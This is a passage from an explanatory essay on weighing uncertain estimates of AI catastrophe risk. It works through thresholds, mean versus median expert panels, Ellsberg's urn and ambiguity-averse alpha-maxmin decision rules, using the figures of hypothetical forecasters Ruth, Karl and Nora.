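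The spread of estimates also matters when the same unknown risk recurs. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent in every century or 30 percent in every century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 60 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second, which averages about 31 percent. Using the average risk of 17.5 percent for every century would give only 15 percent. The average risk is enough for a single century but misleading over several, because surviving the early centuries would be evidence that the risk was low.

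A threshold creates a problem even for a single risk. Suppose Nora ignores any risk below 20 percent.

- If she averages first, her risk is 17.5 percent, which is below the line, so it gets no weight.
- If she applies the line first, Ruth's 5 percent counts as zero and Karl's 30 percent counts in full. The average is then 15 percent.

Neither order is obviously right. Averaging first lets her ignore an even chance that the risk is 30 percent. Applying the threshold first gives weight to a total risk that she claims to ignore, and makes the answer depend on how she divides up her uncertainty. If she simply put the risk at 17.5 percent, the same rule would give it no weight.

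A limit on tolerable risk has the same difficulty. If society must refuse any risk above 20 percent, Nora may go ahead because her average estimate is below that. But she also thinks there is an even chance that the true risk is above 20 percent, and the limit doesn't specify how high that chance has to be before she must refuse.

Thresholds also give people a reason to try to shift estimates slightly. If Nora became 61 percent confident in Karl's figure, her average would be 20.25 percent and the whole risk would count. If a company persuaded her to lower that confidence to 59 percent, her average would be 19.75 percent and none of the risk would count. Any yes-or-no decision creates this incentive, including one based on a break-even probability. But when expected utility is the standard and the break-even probability is 20 percent, the wrong choice at 20.25 percent loses only the equivalent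 of a quarter of a percentage point of risk. With a threshold below which risks are ignored, the same shift could lead society to accept an almost 20 percent risk of catastrophe for a trivial benefit.

Choosing the experts can have the same effect. Suppose a panel has ten members, five at 5 percent and five at 30 percent, and the government appoints one more. If the government uses the median, the new member alone decides whether the panel's figure is 5 or 30 percent. The mean would move only to 16.4 or 18.6 percent.

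### Ellsberg's urn

Nora may feel that 17.5 percent leaves something out, because a risk of unknown size seems worse to her than a known one. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A person chooses between bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, each paying $100 if it wins.

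| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black has a probability below one third, while preferring D to C implies that red and yellow together have a probability below two thirds, so black must be above one third. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with yellow added as a winning colour.

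One rule that allows these choices works with the whole range of probabilities. A person calculates the expected utility of an option at the worst probability in the range and at the best, then takes

α × (worst) + (1 − α) × (best),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the worst. When α is 1, this is the rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989. With a utility of 100 for winning, A is then worth 33, B 0, C 33 and D 67, which fits the common choices.

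If Nora's range runs from 5 to 30 percent, going ahead with AI is worth 70 at worst and 95 at best. If α is 1, she values it at 70, as if Karl were certainly right. She therefore refuses to go ahead when the safe future is worth 80, although she would have gone ahead if she had used the average. With a smaller α, she acts as if the risk were 5 + 25α percent, so when the safe future is worth 80 she refuses if α is above 0.6.

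The rule treats a vague risk as worse than a precise one with the same average, whatever the size of the risk. A person whose range was 1 to 9 percent would act as if the risk were 9 percent. But the rule doesn't make a 30 percent risk different in kind from a 5 percent one. If Ruth and Karl are both sure of their figures, the expected losses are still 5 and 30.

It doesn't always favour caution about AI either, since halting AI may also carry uncertain risks. Suppose halting would leave a risk of catastrophe somewhere between 1 and 31 percent, perhaps because a less careful rival might carry on. The middle of that range is 16 percent, lower than Nora's 17.5 percent for going ahead. But with α at 1 she compares only the worst cases, which are 31 percent for halting and 30 percent for going ahead, so she goes ahead.

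The main objection is that the decision depends on where the range ends. With α at 1, Nora must treat the risk as 30 percent even if she is 99 percent confident in Ruth's figure, as long as she keeps Karl's in the range. It is also hard to say which estimates belong in the range. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. If all of them count, the worst case is certain catastrophe, and any safe future worth more than zero is better than going ahead. If only the middle 90 percent of answers count, the worst case is 70 percent. With the quartiles from December 2024, it is 25 percent. If the safe future is worth 60, the cutoff is 40 percent, so society should refuse under the two wider ranges and go ahead under the narrowest.

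A defender of the rule can reply that the range should include only credible estimates, and that people can often judge which estimates are credible better than they can judge exactly how likely each one is. That may be true for Nora. But a government using the rule would have to decide whose estimates were credible enough to include, and a single extreme forecast, once included, would outweigh all the others.
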